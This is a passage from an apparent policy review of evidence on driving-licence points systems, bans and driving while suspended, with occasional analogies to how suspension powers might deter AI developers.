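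The average of about sixteen months is much less reliable than these examples, because the 20 "durations" measure different things. *Impact of the penalty points system on road traffic injuries in Spain* (Novoa, Pérez and colleagues, 2010) is listed at 18 months, but its data stop in December 2007, exactly 18 months after the law began, so the effect lasted at least that long. An Ontario result of two months measures how long individual drivers stayed careful after a conviction, not how long a new law works. The 24 months listed for the Italian study of the announcement effect were all before the law. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño write that no effect lasted more than two years, but their own table lists a Spanish study with data up to 2009 in which the effect lasted until the data ended.

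So some points systems lost their effect within a year, but the meta-analysis can't establish that they typically do so within eighteen months.

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño attribute the fading of the effect to weak enforcement. Points deter only if drivers think the police will catch them, and many governments introduced the system without enough policing to sustain that belief. In Al Ain, in the United Arab Emirates, a points system had no significant effect on speeding, which the researcher attributed to poor traffic monitoring. Most of the longer-lasting effects come from Spain and Italy, where the media covered the new system heavily. Points may even reduce policing, if the authorities rely on the new penalty and send out fewer patrols. This explanation is plausible, but Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño's meta-analysis did not measure policing in each country and test whether the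 effect lasted longer where there was more of it.

### What happened in Spain

In an earlier study of Spain, *An econometric analysis of the effects of the penalty points system*, Castillo Manzano, Castro Nuño and Pedregal Tercero (2010) used data from the system's first 18 months and estimated that it reduced highway deaths by an average of 12.6%. They expected this effect to take at least two years to disappear. Injuries to vehicle occupants also fell on highways and in towns, but that effect was gone after a year. They found no effect on deaths in towns, the only other outcome they examined.

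The injury result is evidence of fading, because the effect vanished within the study period. The result for deaths is a projection, because the data cover only 18 months and the effect is supposed to disappear after two years. Estimates of when it would disappear also vary, and Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues quote 40 months from the same study.

Rebollo-Sanz, Rodríguez-López and Rodríguez-Planas (2021), in *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety*, reached the opposite conclusion. They estimate that the reform cut crashes by 14%, injuries by 16% and deaths by 14%, and that these effects persisted. The number of drivers committing offences also fell by 14%, and this effect grew over time. They value the net benefit at more than €946 million a year over the first three years.

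*Penalty-Point System, Deterrence and Road Safety* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues, describes their main method. It resembles the comparison of German drivers on either side of a legal cutoff, except that the cutoff is a date. Spain's drivers, roads and fines were nearly the same on 30 June and 1 July 2006, so a sudden drop in crashes between the two days is probably due to the points system. They used police records of every crash outside towns from July 2004 to June 2008, counted by day in each of 50 provinces. They fitted separate curves to the two years before and the two years after the cutoff, and measured the gap between the curves at that date. They also allowed for unemployment, fuel prices, holidays and the season.

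These adjustments change the results considerably. The average number of offending drivers fell by 6% between the two periods, but the adjusted figure was an estimated reduction of 14%. Deaths fell by 26%, but the estimated reduction in this version was 16%.

Several checks support the claim that points caused the drop. Crashes from causes that carry no penalty points, such as a driver's sudden illness or a mechanical breakdown, did not fall, though they should have if Spaniards had simply been driving less. When the researchers tested July 2008 as a false start date for the reform, they found no drop. Controlling for the number of traffic police and speed cameras hardly changed the results.

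The drop was also larger for offences that carried more points, as deterrence theory predicts. The number of drivers facing a four-point penalty fell by 12%, a six-point penalty by 24%, and an eight-point penalty by 29%. In Italy, however, most of the improvement came from more people wearing seat belts and helmets, where the penalty for not doing so was five points, rather than from less speeding or drink-driving, where it was ten. Putting on a seat belt is easy, so even a moderate threat may be enough to make people do it.

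Less than 1% of these Spanish drivers' licences were suspended, and that share stayed stable. Drivers with the standard 12 points could lose at most eight in a day, so hardly anyone could have run out of points on the first day. The early drop must therefore be almost entirely due to deterrence, and mostly general deterrence, because few drivers had yet lost a point.

The study counts offenders only if they were involved in a crash, so it can't show how many people sped without crashing. The comparison at the cutoff measures a jump on a single date, so it can't show what happened a year or two later. The 2018 version infers that the effect lasted partly from similar results with one and two years of data on each side, but both estimates measure the jump on the same date. The 2021 version addresses this by adding a *difference-in-differences* estimate, which compares the change in a group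 affected by the law with the change in a group that was not. The claim that the effect lasted depends mainly on that estimate.

Two other teams estimated how Spain would have fared without a points system. They used *synthetic control*, a method that combines other countries in the proportions that best match Spain before the reform, then compares Spain with that combination afterwards. Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues' synthetic Spain was 73% Belgium, 18% Slovakia, 8% Portugal and 1% Sweden. In 2007 Spain had 15% fewer road deaths per head than this synthetic version, and the gap then widened. *Points To Save Lives*, by Almunia and Gaete, used a similar method and found 20% fewer deaths over five years.

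Spain had 5.3 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2010, compared with 7.5 in the synthetic version of Spain, a reduction of 29%. Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues report a 40% reduction by 2009 and 2010, which is too high by their own numbers. They get about 41% only by dividing the difference of 2.2 by 5.3 instead of 7.5.

Even the 29% figure can't be attributed entirely to the points system. Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the system's effect from that of the criminal law reform of December 2007. The recession also hit Spain's economy and jobs much harder than Belgium's, so a comparison group weighted three-quarters to Belgium is a poor guide to how much Spaniards would have driven in 2010.

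The Spanish studies agree fairly closely that points and the accompanying publicity cut deaths by roughly 13 to 16% in the first year or two. Deaths then stayed low, and the claim that the effect on deaths faded rests on a projection. Researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement after December 2007 was due to points. Points may also have had no effect on some groups. Pulido, Molist and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of the Penalty Point System on road traffic accident mortality*, found no effect on deaths among men of high socioeconomic status. This counts against the argument that the threat of losing a licence deters rich people who are not deterred by fines.

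### The 2025 meta-analysis

A newer review is more optimistic about points systems. In *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety*, Alonso, Faus and colleagues (2025) also selected 26 studies. They report that points systems reduced "negative outcomes" by about 21% overall, deaths by 10% and injuries by 9%, and recommend that more countries adopt them.

These averages come from 25 estimates in only 10 of the 26 studies. The overall figure of 21% is larger than the figures for deaths and injuries because it also includes crashes, traffic tickets and people not wearing seat belts. Seat-belt use can change very quickly. In the Italian region of Veneto, the share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from 54% to 83% in three months. That improved safety, but readers may well assume that the 21% refers only to crashes.

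Alonso and colleagues weighted each estimate by its sample size, which was often the number of crashes, injuries or tickets that a study counted. Studies of large populations or common offences therefore have more influence, even if their design is weak. A first-year report on Brazil's 1998 traffic code supplies 47% of the total weight. That code raised fines at the same time as it introduced points, and the report only compares figures from before and after the change. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño excluded studies of this kind.

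About 81% of the weight in the average for deaths comes from six estimates of the same event, Spain's 2006 reform, and several of them count many of the same deaths. Treating them as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. The estimates in the average also vary widely, and sampling error explains less than 1% of the variation, so the average of 10% is a poor prediction for any particular country.

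Only two of the 26 studies followed the same people over time. National statistics can show whether deaths fell without such tracking, but they can't show how much of the fall came from more careful driving and how much from dangerous drivers being off the road.

Alonso and colleagues did not test whether the effect of points systems fades over time. They pooled results from the first months with results from several years later, instead of grouping the estimates by the time since each system started. They do note that crashes in Spain began to rise again in 2013. Elsewhere they cite the 15 to 20% reduction from the 2012 meta-analysis and conclude that there has been a "sustained reduction", although that meta-analysis argued that the reduction was *not* sustained. The 2025 review adds some support for the view that points systems save lives at first, but provides no evidence about how long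 they do so.

### Why an effect might fade

The most common explanation is that months of advertising and news coverage lead drivers to overestimate their risk of being caught at first. They then speed a few times without being stopped, and gradually learn how low the risk is.

Suppose a driver initially believes that one speeding trip in 20 will get her penalty points, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had made 20 such trips and been caught once. After 80 more trips without a penalty, she expects a penalty on one trip in 100, a fifth of her original estimate. If she speeds twice a week, this takes about nine months. Her estimate may fall this much even if the law and the number of police stay the same.

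A driver who stops speeding altogether doesn't learn from her own trips that she is less likely to be caught than she thought, so she may stay careful for years. Learning would therefore make the deterrent effect fade only partly, mainly among people who still break the rules now and then. The fade would also be slower in a country where the police catch many offenders, because drivers there overestimate the risk by less.

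Other explanations are possible. Police may cut back patrols once the new system seems to be working, in which case drivers are right to think that the risk has fallen. Drivers may also stop thinking about points when the advertisements end, without having changed their minds about the risk. The first explanation calls for more patrols, while a reminder might be enough for the second.

To test whether learning is responsible, researchers would need to ask drivers every few months how likely they think they are to be caught. If it is, their estimates should jump when the system starts and then fall towards the true rate. Offences should rise as the estimates fall, even where policing stays constant. Offences should also return faster on roads without cameras than next to a fixed camera, where the risk is obvious and drivers have no overestimate to correct.

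None of these studies tracked drivers' beliefs in this way, so the explanation remains a guess. The closest evidence comes from Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues, who found that Spaniards' Google searches for the points licence peaked around the start date and then dropped quickly. Months with more searches had fewer offenders, which suggests that attention matters. But the estimated effect of the reform barely changed when they controlled for searches, so public attention can't explain all of it. Al Ain's results are harder to explain with the learning theory, which predicts an initial drop even where policing is weak. Speeding there didn't fall significantly even in the first three months.

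More policing should help under either the learning theory or the theory that patrols were cut. *From legislation to compliance*, a later study of Spanish road deaths from 2005 to 2015, fits this. It found that legal reforms such as the points licence reduced deaths for varying lengths of time, and that police checks and speed cameras reinforced the reforms. It argues that the public has to see a penalty as unavoidable.

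If drivers learn in this way, any new penalty that authorities seldom use will look most effective soon after it starts. A government might give itself the power to suspend AI systems, find a year later that developers were testing more and launching later, and wrongly expect this to last. Suppose several incidents then pass without a suspension, and the developer in the earlier example lowers its estimate of the risk of suspension from one in two to one in ten. A suspension would then have to cost it five times as much, about $667 million, for the precaution to be worthwhile.

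AI developers might learn how likely penalties are more slowly than drivers do, because each company has few grave incidents of its own to learn from. But they can also learn from their competitors' incidents. If a widely reported incident brings no penalty, every developer could lower its estimate of the chance of being penalized at once, whereas few other drivers find out when someone gets away with speeding. If the order against Fable 5 raised developers' estimates, those estimates will probably fall again unless governments issue another order within a few years.

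## Studies of individual drivers close to losing their licence or just back from a ban

Unlike national crash totals, records of individual drivers can show whether the drivers who improved were the ones with the most to fear from a ban. On any given day, a Quebec driver with two demerit points and one with 14 are subject to the same law, advertising and policing. A recession or a publicity campaign affects both, so it can't easily explain why only the driver with 14 points starts to drive more carefully.

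Drivers with 14 points, like drivers who receive bans, are worse than average to begin with, so simply comparing them with other drivers would wrongly suggest that points make people drive worse. Most studies that follow individuals try to get round this problem, and some succeed much better than others.

### Whether drivers near the limit take more care

Pinquet and colleagues' theory predicts that effort rises with every point. They tested it on the records of 41,290 Quebec licences from 1985 to 1992. Quebec took licences away at 12 points until 1990 and at 15 points afterwards. The researchers estimated how often drivers with each number of points committed further offences and had accidents, adjusting for age, sex, place of residence and several other characteristics.

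| Points held | Share of drivers | Risk of another offence (no points = 1) | Risk of an accident (no points = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.7% | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0.4% | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| 12 | 0.04% | 1.46 | 2.25 |

The risk of another offence rises as drivers accumulate up to seven points, as expected if points mainly identify bad drivers. It then falls, and a driver with nine points is 19% less likely to offend than one with seven. If nobody responded to the threat of losing their licence, drivers with nine points would offend more than those with seven, so Pinquet and colleagues conclude that the threat changes behaviour. Its effect is probably larger than 19%, because it also had to offset the greater tendency of drivers with nine points to offend.

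The risk starts to fall at the point when Quebec's public insurer, which manages the licences, sends drivers a warning letter, so some drivers may be responding to the letter rather than keeping count of their demerit points themselves.

Even so, the threat of suspension did little to reduce the total number of offences, because only about 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points. Offences fell by 15% after Quebec introduced a points-based insurance premium in 1992, although the premium added an average of only about $12 to the expected cost of an offence, on top of a typical fine of $130. The premium applied to everyone in Quebec, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, but a small penalty that affects most drivers may well prevent more offences than a large one that affects very few.

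Accident risk, by contrast, kept rising up to ten points, and the estimates beyond that rest on very few drivers. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that their data mix accidents the driver caused with accidents caused by someone else, which would make any improvement harder to detect. They also suggest that drivers near the limit may just watch more carefully for radar. If so, the threat led them to avoid tickets without making them much safer. An AI developer close to a threshold could likewise put its effort into reducing the failings that a regulator counts.

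A points system may also lead drivers to choose their offences more carefully. Benedettini and Nicita (2011), in *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, argue that Italian drivers treat points as a budget and use them on the offences most worthwhile to them. Someone who values speed might start wearing a seat belt, which is easy, and keep speeding. Benedettini and Nicita add that drivers who feel safer in a belt may take more risks (the Peltzman effect).

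### What happens when points expire

If the threat of losing a licence makes drivers careful, they should take less care when it recedes. Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, tested this by comparing drivers who start with the same number of points. For example, two people might each have ten points on 1 April. One was convicted of a three-point offence in April two years earlier, so she will drop to seven during the month, while the other will stay at ten. Chandler compared how many drivers of each kind committed an offence in the following two months, using a database of almost 3 million Quebec drivers. The database's size matters because drivers near the limit are rare. By Chandler's count, Pinquet and colleagues had only 16 drivers with 13 or 14 points, whereas Chandler had almost 20,000 observations in that range.

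Among drivers with ten points, 12.2% of those who had three points expire committed an offence, compared with 8.1% of those who didn't. Among drivers with 14 points, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%. The risk of offending rose by about 50% in the first group and 80% in the second. Drivers with eight points or fewer did not become less careful when points expired. At some point levels they seemed to offend slightly less, which Chandler attributes to gaps in the data.

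This pattern fits the theory that the last few points matter most, but not perfectly. For example, the increase was much smaller at 11 points than at ten, which the theory does not predict.

The drivers also began to offend more before their points expired, by about as much as afterwards. This could mean that the two groups were different all along, but the theory also predicts it, because drivers should gradually take less care as the expiry date approaches.

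Quebec's rules made it even easier to relax early. New points counted only from the date of conviction, so a driver could delay them by contesting a ticket until old points expired. Drivers who stood to lose their licence over their latest offence took three to four months longer than others to be convicted. Chandler also argues that if the groups had different driving habits, the gap should appear at every number of points, but it appears only at nine or more.

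Recent convictions could explain part of Chandler's estimate of 50 to 80%. If two drivers have the same number of points and only one has points about to expire, the other driver's convictions must on average be more recent, and a recent conviction may make people careful for a while whatever their total. The true effect of the threat is probably smaller than Chandler's estimate, but larger than the 19% that Pinquet and colleagues could demonstrate.

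Chandler measured driving in 2010, 32 years after Quebec introduced points. In other places drivers' response to points seems to have weakened much sooner. Benedettini and Nicita, in *Warning, Learning and Specific Deterrence*, followed 50,000 randomly chosen Italian drivers from July 2003, when the points system started, to May 2009. Points deterred repeat offenders at first, but the effect faded.

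*How Effective Are Non-monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) used Denmark's introduction of points to estimate that drivers with at least one point cut their offences by 9 to 34%, with larger cuts among those with more points. In Quebec, no effect appeared below nine points, but the Danish limit is only three, so a Danish driver with one point is already a third of the way to it.

*Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that this effect lasted for two years after the Danish reform and then faded. Conditional suspension, a kind of probation that leaves the driver on the road, had lasting effects. This suggests that points deter drivers less once they seem like a distant warning, while drivers who are one mistake away from a ban keep taking the threat seriously. The 2010 results from Quebec fit that explanation. So do those of TØI,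 Norway's transport research institute, which found that drivers at risk of losing their licence became less likely to reoffend, and that drivers with many points were the most likely to say they had changed.

Abay and Kahsay also found that punished drivers mainly avoided the type of offence they had been punished for. Similarly, an AI developer suspended over one jailbreak may block that jailbreak thoroughly but test no harder for anything else.

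### Whether a short ban changes how people drive afterwards

The effect of threatening a ban is hard to separate from the effect of serving one, because the drivers who serve bans are the ones the threat failed to deter. The best solution so far is *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. It works only if they can't control exactly which side they land on.

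The cutoff can be a date, as in the Spanish study by Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues. De Paola, Scoppa and Falcone (2013), in *The deterrent effects of the penalty points system for driving offences*, used the start of Italy's points system as the cutoff and estimated that the system reduced accidents by about 9% and deaths by about 30%. They controlled for weather, police patrols, speed cameras, petrol prices and unemployment. But the estimates are national, so they can't show which drivers changed their behaviour or whether being close to the limit mattered.

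Gehrsitz studied a cutoff that applied to each driver separately. German authorities normally impose a one-month ban on anyone who exceeds a speed limit by at least 26 km/h twice within a year. The year begins when the first penalty takes legal effect, typically about two months after the offence, which confuses even people who know the rule. If drivers had been keeping track, many would have waited until the year ended to speed again, and offences would have clustered just after day 365. Gehrsitz found no such cluster among 31,400 repeat speeders.

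Only about three-quarters of the drivers inside the 365 days lost their licence, because courts spared some who appealed or who badly needed a car, while 1.7% of those outside it lost theirs for other reasons. Drivers just inside the cutoff were about 3 percentage points less likely to reoffend within a year than those just outside it. Many of them never served a ban, so the effect on those banned because of the rule must be larger. Gehrsitz estimates it at about 5 points. About 25% of all the drivers reoffended, so this is a reduction of 20%, the figure the study is known for, though the data are consistent with anything from about 8% to 30%.

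Time off the road doesn't explain the result, because Gehrsitz followed the banned drivers for an extra month to make up for the one they missed. A harsher penalty next time doesn't explain it either, because drivers on both sides of the cutoff received the same fines and points and faced the same penalties for a further offence. The effect was about as large over six months as over 15, so it didn't fade quickly. But 15 months is too short to support Gehrsitz's description of the drivers as permanently deterred.

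Banned drivers may have reoffended less because they had learned about the 365-day rule. To test this, Gehrsitz looked at drivers who fell under the rule but kept their licence, and who therefore also knew about it. They reoffended about as often as drivers outside the cutoff (26.1% and 26.4%), compared with 23.8% for banned drivers. This comparison is weaker than the main one because drivers who persuade a court that they need their car for work probably drive more than average, which gives them more chances to reoffend.

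That leaves the experience of the ban itself, but it isn't clear how it changed behaviour. A month without a car may make the threat of another ban more vivid by showing drivers how unpleasant it would be. Some drivers may also have found that they could manage with the train, and driven less afterwards. The registry doesn't record how far anyone drives, so this remains possible. Unlike in Denmark, drivers banned for speeding seem to have committed fewer offences of other kinds as well as speeding less.

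Most older studies separate the effect of a ban less clearly from the effect of time spent off the road. Masten and Peck's *Problem driver remediation* (2004) combined 35 studies of 106 measures for drivers with bad records, ranging from warning letters to revocation. It excluded penalties for drink-driving. On average, the measures reduced crashes by 6% and offences by 8%. Suspension and revocation had by far the largest effects, reducing crashes by 17% and offences by 21%. Warning letters and hearings had smaller effects, and leaflets had none.

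However, Masten and Peck warn that much or all of the effect of suspension could come from people driving less, or more carefully, while the ban lasts. For example, if a ban lasts three months and drivers cut their mileage by two-thirds during it, they will have 17% fewer crashes over the year even if they drive no differently afterwards.

Masten and Peck found that measures that reduced offences tended to reduce crashes, but the correlation was only 0.30. Gehrsitz, Chandler and Abay all measured offences. Their results are good evidence that drivers respond to penalties, but they don't show how many crashes the penalties prevented.

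The evidence on drink-drivers is mixed. In de Figueiredo's Arkansas study, the drop in reoffending barely outlasted the suspensions. But Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers just above and just below the legal alcohol limit and found that those just above it were up to 17% less likely to reoffend. Passing a second limit, which brings harsher penalties, reduced reoffending by a further 9%. These drivers faced fines, higher insurance premiums, suspension and sometimes jail, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from losing the licence.

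### How long the effect of a conviction lasts

Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003), in *Traffic-law enforcement and risk of death from motor-vehicle crashes*, compared each driver with himself to avoid comparing good drivers with bad ones. They took 8,975 licensed Ontario drivers who had been in fatal crashes and checked whether each had a traffic conviction in the month before the crash and in the same month a year earlier. If convictions make people careful, fewer drivers should have one in the month before the crash than in the earlier month.

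In the month before the crash, 135 drivers were convicted, compared with 204 in the earlier month. Six were convicted in both, so they can't show a difference between the two months. Excluding them leaves 129 against 198, a ratio of 0.65, so a conviction appears to cut the risk of a fatal crash by about 35% over the following month. The benefit was considerably smaller by the second month and no longer statistically significant by the third or fourth.

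Points seemed to matter more than the conviction itself. A speeding conviction that carried points reduced the risk by 51%, while one that brought only a fine had no effect. The benefit didn't grow in proportion to the number of points. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that moderate penalties of around three points are useful, and estimate that every 80,000 convictions prevent one death.

The same method later gave the opposite result in Australia. *Relationship between penalties for road traffic infringements and crash risk in Queensland* (2015) covered the state's drivers from 1995 to 2010. As *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers* reports, their crash risk was up to three times higher in the month after an infringement than in a similar period a year earlier. The explanation offered is that drivers often get tickets during a spell of risky driving. For example,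 a man who has started commuting late at night is more likely both to get a ticket and to crash. Comparing drivers with themselves controls for permanent differences between people, but not for temporary changes like this.

Redelmeier and colleagues recognised that bias and argued that it would make their 35% estimate for Ontario too low. They may be right, but the Queensland result shows that the bias can be large enough to hide any benefit. The Ontario estimate needs some support from other study designs before anyone relies on it.

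Even if the Ontario result is correct, it doesn't contradict the 15 months of improvement in Germany, because a month without driving is much harder to forget than an ordinary conviction. A driver who gets only a $100 fine and some points may forget them within a few months.

### Quick, likely penalties and slow, severe ones

Some US drink-driving laws suspend a driver's licence soon after a failed breath test (preconviction laws), while others suspend it only after a conviction in court (postconviction laws). Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007), in *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement*, compared the two in 46 states using data on fatal crashes from 1976 to 2002. Preconviction laws reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, saving an estimated 800 or more lives a year, while postconviction laws had no detectable effect.

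This study used state totals, so it can't show how individual drivers responded to a ban. But it found that preconviction laws worked about equally well for drivers at all levels of drinking, including those below the legal limit. Drivers below the limit would rarely have lost their licence for drinking, so the laws probably discouraged people in general from drinking before they drove, as well as removing offenders from the road.

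Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina attribute the effect to the speed of the punishment. But a preconviction suspension is also more certain, since a driver can't escape it by hiring a good lawyer or pleading guilty to something else. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of certainty.

Research on speed cameras comes closer to isolating the effect of how quickly punishment arrives. An early version of this work by Dušek and colleagues found that a speeding ticket had more than twice the effect if it arrived within a month of the offence. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) later followed more than a million cars and found that after a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending by 70%. Higher fines added little. Drivers seem to have learned from the ticket that the cameras do lead to penalties. A ban might work differently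 from a fine, but the result supports Nagin's view that certainty deters more than severity.

Italy introduced a points system, which imposes a mild penalty that drivers can easily incur, and later a law on "road homicide", which threatens heavy punishment in the rare cases when someone is hurt or killed. *Points or Prison?* (Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin, 2021) found that injuries and deaths fell more after the points system than after the road homicide law. Some of the difference may be because the points system came first, when there was more bad driving to correct. A law that suspends AI systems only after a grave incident would resemble the road homicide law.

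Participants in South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme take alcohol tests several times a day and are punished immediately if they fail, which makes punishment about as quick and certain as it can be. APPAM's *Criminal Deterrence*, a summary from an American association of policy researchers, reports that repeat offenders in the programme were less likely to be arrested in the following 12 months. But constant testing also keeps people sober while they are enrolled, so deterrence may not fully explain the result.

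These results suggest that a short ban that offenders can count on receiving works better than a long one that they probably won't receive. They don't show that a short ban works better when both are equally certain, because none of these studies compares bans of different lengths for the same offence. Imposing a penalty quickly also doesn't make up for its being unpredictable. The order against Fable 5 came very quickly, but no developer could have known beforehand what would trigger it.

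### Drivers who carry on regardless

A penalty can lower the average reoffending rate while changing the behaviour of only a few people. Of 100 German speeders like those Gehrsitz studied, about 25 would reoffend within a year without a ban, and about 20 would do so after one. The other 75 would not reoffend either way. The ban therefore stops about five drivers from reoffending, while four out of five of those who would reoffend without a ban still do so after one.

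Drivers one point away from losing their licence behave similarly. In Chandler's data, 5.9% of those who stayed at 14 points committed another offence within two months. At that rate, about three in ten would offend within a year. Quebec revoked 29,985 licences in 2009, and most of those drivers had presumably already received a warning letter.

Some of these drivers may be unlucky, or drive so much for work that they collect tickets despite being careful. Others probably resemble the reckless drivers in Bourgeon and Picard's model, who don't respond to incentives. The two groups are hard to tell apart from their driving records. In Ontario, the drop in risk after a conviction was about the same for drivers with four or more earlier convictions as for those with fewer, so a long record alone doesn't mean that a driver won't respond to penalties.

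The exception was drivers whose licences had been suspended. Redelmeier and colleagues found 4,861 of them in fatal crashes, about 35% of the drivers they examined, although Ontario suspended only about 0.6% of drivers a year. Convictions did not make this group any safer, and their risk appeared to rise by 16%, though that could be chance. For drivers like these, a suspension can prevent crashes only by keeping them off the road, and many drive anyway.

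## Driving while suspended and other ways round a ban

A driving ban keeps a persistent offender off the road only if he obeys it or the police enforce it. Otherwise it can at most make him drive less often or more carefully. Some people avoid being banned at all, by getting somebody else to take their penalty points or by persuading a court to let them keep their licence.

### How many suspended drivers keep driving

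American researchers often write that up to 75% of suspended drivers keep driving. That figure is the top of a range, and it is old. DeYoung (1997), in *An Evaluation of the Specific Deterrent Effect of Vehicle Impoundment*, takes it from studies published in 1965 and 1980. Roth and colleagues (2007) give the same figure for drink-drivers with revoked licences, citing Ross and Gonzales's 1988 study of such drivers among others, but add that they drive "to some extent". The figure therefore includes people who drove to hospital once in six months as well as people who drove to work every day.

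Most estimates depend on drivers admitting the offence or the police catching them, so they are probably too low.

For *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2002), McCartt, Geary and Nissen avoided this problem by hiring private detectives. The detectives secretly watched 93 people who had lost their licences after a first drink-driving conviction, 57 in Milwaukee and 36 in Bergen County, New Jersey. They watched each person for four hours on a weekday morning and four hours on a Friday or Saturday evening, near the end of the suspension. In Milwaukee 53% drove at least once in those eight hours, compared with 22% in Bergen County.

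Many of the people not seen driving never left home. Among those who did go out, 88% drove in Milwaukee and 36% in Bergen County. These higher figures understate the ban's effect because they leave out people who stayed at home for lack of a licence. The lower figures overstate it because the detectives watched only eight hours of suspensions that lasted months.

New Jersey punished driving during a drink-driving suspension with at least ten days in jail, another one to two years without a licence, a fine and higher insurance charges. Wisconsin had no minimum penalty. In group discussions, New Jersey drivers were much more afraid of getting caught than Wisconsin drivers, and many had rearranged their work and home lives to comply.

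The tougher law may not explain the whole difference, because the drivers also differed. Two-thirds of the Milwaukee group had already had a licence suspended for something other than drink-driving in the previous five years, compared with 17% in Bergen County. Nearly half were already suspended when the police arrested them for drink-driving. McCartt and colleagues also left out Milwaukee drivers who had obtained a permit to drive to work, who were probably the most concerned to stay within the law.

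Conviction records give much lower figures. Carnegie and Eger (2009), in *Reasons for Driver License Suspension, Recidivism, and Crash Involvement*, followed 78,123 suspended drivers in six US states between 2002 and 2006. Of those suspended for their driving, only 3.4% were later convicted of driving while suspended, but 29% were later convicted of a moving violation, such as speeding, which necessarily involves driving. Carnegie and Eger describe these as offences during the suspension, but they seem to have counted everything after the first suspension, so some drivers may have had their licences back by then.

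Even so, the 3.4% is clearly a poor measure of how many people drove while suspended. Earlier studies in New Jersey and Oregon, which Carnegie and Eger cite, found that about 25% of suspended drivers were later convicted of it. Drivers in those two states are unlikely to break their suspensions at seven times the rate of other suspended drivers, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in policing, prosecution and record-keeping.

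Police miss many suspended drivers partly because a suspended licence looks exactly like a valid one. Parrish (2013), in *The Problem of Suspended and Revoked Drivers Who Avoid Detection*, had officers in Sacramento record the licence of every driver at 17 roadside checkpoints, then looked up all 13,705 in the state's database. About 3% were suspended, and 41% of those had passed through undetected by showing a card they should have surrendered. Officers usually spent less than 30 seconds with each driver and didn't check the database.

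A suspended driver could easily keep their licence card by ignoring the letter asking for it, claiming to have lost it, or ordering a duplicate before the department had processed the suspension. Drivers suspended over insurance were especially likely to keep theirs, and the department had sent 89% of them a letter that didn't ask for the card back.

### Whether they drive less, or more carefully

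Suspended drivers generally say they drive less and take more care, mainly to avoid the police. Brar (2012), in *Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California*, cites Ross and Gonzales and two other studies for this. The New Jersey detectives provide some independent support. They watched 28 of the Bergen County drivers again after those drivers got their licences back. They saw seven of the 28 driving during the suspension and 15 afterwards. The number who travelled only by other means fell from 12 to two. The ban roughly halved the number seen driving, though this is a small group in a place with unusually strict penalties. In Milwaukee only three of the 57 got their licences back, too few for a comparison.

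Nobody observed how well these drivers drove, so researchers usually rely on crash data instead. But crash counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much suspended drivers drive. *Estimating the Exposure and Fatal Crash Rates of Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers* (DeYoung, Peck and Helander, 1997) addresses this with a method called *quasi-induced exposure*, which uses two-vehicle crashes in which only one driver was at fault. The innocent drivers are involved by chance, so they should be a roughly random sample of the people on the road. If suspended drivers are at fault in these crashes more often than they are innocent, they are more dangerous than average for the amount they drive.

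Brar applied this method to 8,770 fatal crashes in California from 1987 to 2009. Suspended drivers were 13.0% of the drivers at fault but only 5.8% of the innocent ones, a ratio of 2.23. For drivers with valid licences, the figures were 77.5% and 90.1%, a ratio of 0.86. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that suspended drivers were about 2.6 times as likely as validly licensed drivers to cause a fatal crash, relative to how much they drove. The figure for drivers who had no licence was 2.7.

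DeYoung and colleagues had earlier found 3.7 for suspended drivers and 4.9 for unlicensed ones, using crashes from 1987 to 1992. Those figures are higher than Brar's partly because of how the earlier study assigned fault. It treated drivers as at fault if the police had cited them for a violation, and the police rarely cite drivers who died. When Brar used the investigating officer's judgement of fault for the same six years, the figure for suspended drivers fell from 3.7 to 2.5.

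Even the lower figure may be somewhat too high if officers are quicker to blame a driver they know has no valid licence. Brar thinks this is unlikely in a fatal crash, where the officer may have to defend the report in court, but has no data on it. The method also covers only about 10% of California's fatal crashes, since it excludes single-vehicle crashes and those involving a truck or a motorcycle.

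The ratio of 2.6 compares suspended drivers with the average licensed driver, not with how they drove before the ban, so it doesn't show that suspension makes people drive worse, or even that they take no extra care. Suspended drivers are younger, with 47% of those in these crashes in their twenties, compared with 26% of the licensed drivers. The ratio also includes only people who broke the ban. If the more careful half of suspended drivers stay at home, those still on the road will look worse than the group as a whole.

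The average 17% reduction in crashes that Masten and Peck found is a better guide to the effect of suspension, because it comes from comparing suspended problem drivers with similar drivers who weren't suspended. The two results are compatible, since a suspended driver can be safer than he would have been with a licence and still be much more dangerous than other drivers.

It is less certain that suspended drivers greatly reduce their driving. They made up 5.8% of the drivers not at fault in the crashes Brar studied and 3% of the drivers at Sacramento's checkpoints, while the state estimated that about 4% of licensed drivers were under suspension. If suspended drivers had mostly stopped driving, both shares should be far below 4%. But the figures come from different years and places, and DeYoung and colleagues concluded that their method is unsuitable for estimating how many suspended drivers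 are on the road.

### Bans for things other than driving

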